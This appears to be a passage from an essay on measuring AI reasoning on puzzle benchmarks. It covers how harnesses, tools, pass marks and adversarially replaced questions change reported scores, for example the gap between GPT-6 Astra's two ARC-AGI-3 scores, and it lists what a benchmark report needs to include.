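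Lawsen asked several models to write a short program that prints the moves for a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, rather than list the moves themselves. The models did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, compared with about 330,000 for a full list, although Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues object that the standard program is probably in the training data, so writing it shows little about reasoning. That objection is reasonable, but writing the program still tests whether a model knows the method. Listing the moves isn't a better test of understanding, because it tests whether the model can follow that method hundreds of times without a slip.

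In Waugh's test, tools let models make one move at a time, check with a program which rule they had broken and where, and start again. On the same 84 puzzles, GPT-5.2 at its highest effort solved 20.2% with a single answer and 56.0% with the tools. Claude Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning solved none of 30 puzzles with a single answer and nine with the tools. With extended reasoning, it improved only from 28.6% to 33.3% on the 84 puzzles when given the tools.

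These attempts had a median of 29 turns, and the longest had 1,221. One run with the tools can therefore include many failed tries, each followed by reliable feedback, and still count as a single success if the last try works. Comparing such a run with one unaided answer is a bit like comparing pass@k with pass@1, except that a model with tools also learns from its mistakes. Technical errors also matter more in long runs. Timeouts and similar faults affected 28% of GPT-5.2's attempts on one set of puzzles and 40% on another, so its success rate depends on whether testers count those attempts as failures.

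More elaborate software can also make results worse. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro work on the Tower of Hanoi together, the pair began to struggle at four disks. They usually made no illegal moves but went back and forth without finishing.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The harness can change a model's score even when it gives the model no new tools. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small, unfamiliar games in which a model must work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

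In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes from one request to the next. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for the model. The scores partly reflect how few actions the model needed, so they aren't simple pass rates.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
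| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. When the effort setting is the same, the gap ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to more than 80 at low effort. Someone who tested GPT-6 Astra only at low effort in the Standard harness would have concluded that it was bad at these games, even though it could play almost all of them well when it kept its earlier reasoning.

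The better harness also cost less, at about $19,000 for the 99.9% score compared with about $26,000 for the 62.7% score. On the games that the model solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter, presumably because it didn't have to work things out again.

ARC Prize now publishes both scores, because the Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features built for it. Publishing both is better than choosing one. The higher score is more informative about whether GPT-6 Astra has the ability at all, since nothing in the Provider Adapter solves the games for it.

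### A pass mark of 20%

Testers can also hide rare successes after the runs are over by setting a minimum success rate. An informal test posted online in March 2025 used newly invented puzzles that require no advanced mathematics. In one, the solver must use a balance scale to find a counterfeit ball among 13, while almost never weighing the same ball twice. The author proposed crediting a model with a difficulty level only if it answers at least 20% of the questions at that level correctly.

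A model with a 15% chance of solving every question would get no credit under this rule, even though it would solve about 80% of them at least once in ten runs each. The rule is also unreliable for models near the pass mark. On a test of ten questions with one run each, a model with a 15% chance of solving each question would reach the pass mark 46% of the time, and one with a 25% chance would miss it 24% of the time.

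When models suddenly began to solve some of the puzzles they had repeatedly failed, the author replaced those puzzles with new ones that the models failed. Keeping only questions that models fail makes low scores almost inevitable, as it does in other benchmarks built this way. It also makes it hard to take at face value the author's conclusion that the models' real reasoning ability was about 50 times lower than contest scores suggested.

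Any single pass mark has the same weakness. A tester who uses one can also publish the Cover@τ curve, so that readers can see how the result would change with a pass mark of 1%, 20% or 80%.

### What a report should include

*Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) reports its test conditions clearly. It names the three models and their effort settings and describes both prompts. Each model gave 100 separate responses per puzzle in each condition, with a limit of 8,192 tokens and no tools, retries or feedback. Between 98.0% and 99.9% of the responses were valid. The one vague detail is the use of each company's default sampling settings, which the company can change later.

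For readers to find and check rare successes, a report needs to include:

- the number of correct runs on each problem, from which anyone can calculate pass@k, pass^k or Cover@τ;
- the total number of runs on each problem, including those that crashed, hit a limit or broke the required format, and how the testers counted them;
- the exact model version, prompt, temperature, top-p, token limit, reasoning effort, tools and harness;
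- the rule for when to stop;
- the guess rate for each problem, or at least the form of the answer;
- full transcripts of the rare correct runs, along with some failed runs on the same problems.

Publishing transcripts can leak a benchmark's answers into future training data. If the problems are private, the testers can show the transcripts to outside reviewers instead.

The following invented results show why this much detail is useful. Testers run a model 20 times on each of five puzzles, having chosen the number of runs in advance.

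| Puzzle | Correct runs | Guess rate | Runs cut off by the token limit | Reasoning in the correct runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | Almost 0 | 0 | Sound |
| 2 | 14 | Almost 0 | 0 | Sound |
| 3 | 1 | 25% | 0 | No reason given for the answer |
| 4 | 1 | Almost 0 | 3 | Sound |
| 5 | 0 | Almost 0 | 12 | |

Three newspapers could correctly report different scores for the model. One could say that it solves 80% of the puzzles, because it solved four of the five at least once. Another could give its pass rate, 36%. A third could say that it can be trusted on only 20%, because it solved just one puzzle every time.

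The other columns help explain the rare successes. Puzzles 3 and 4 each have one correct run, but blind guessing would have solved puzzle 3 about five times, so that success is no evidence of ability. Excluding it lowers the share of puzzles solved from 80% to 60%. The success on puzzle 4 is real, although the model's chance of solving that puzzle in a single run could be anywhere from 0.1% to 25%. On puzzle 5, the token limit ended more than half of the runs, so the testers would learn more from raising the limit than from another 20 runs under the same conditions.
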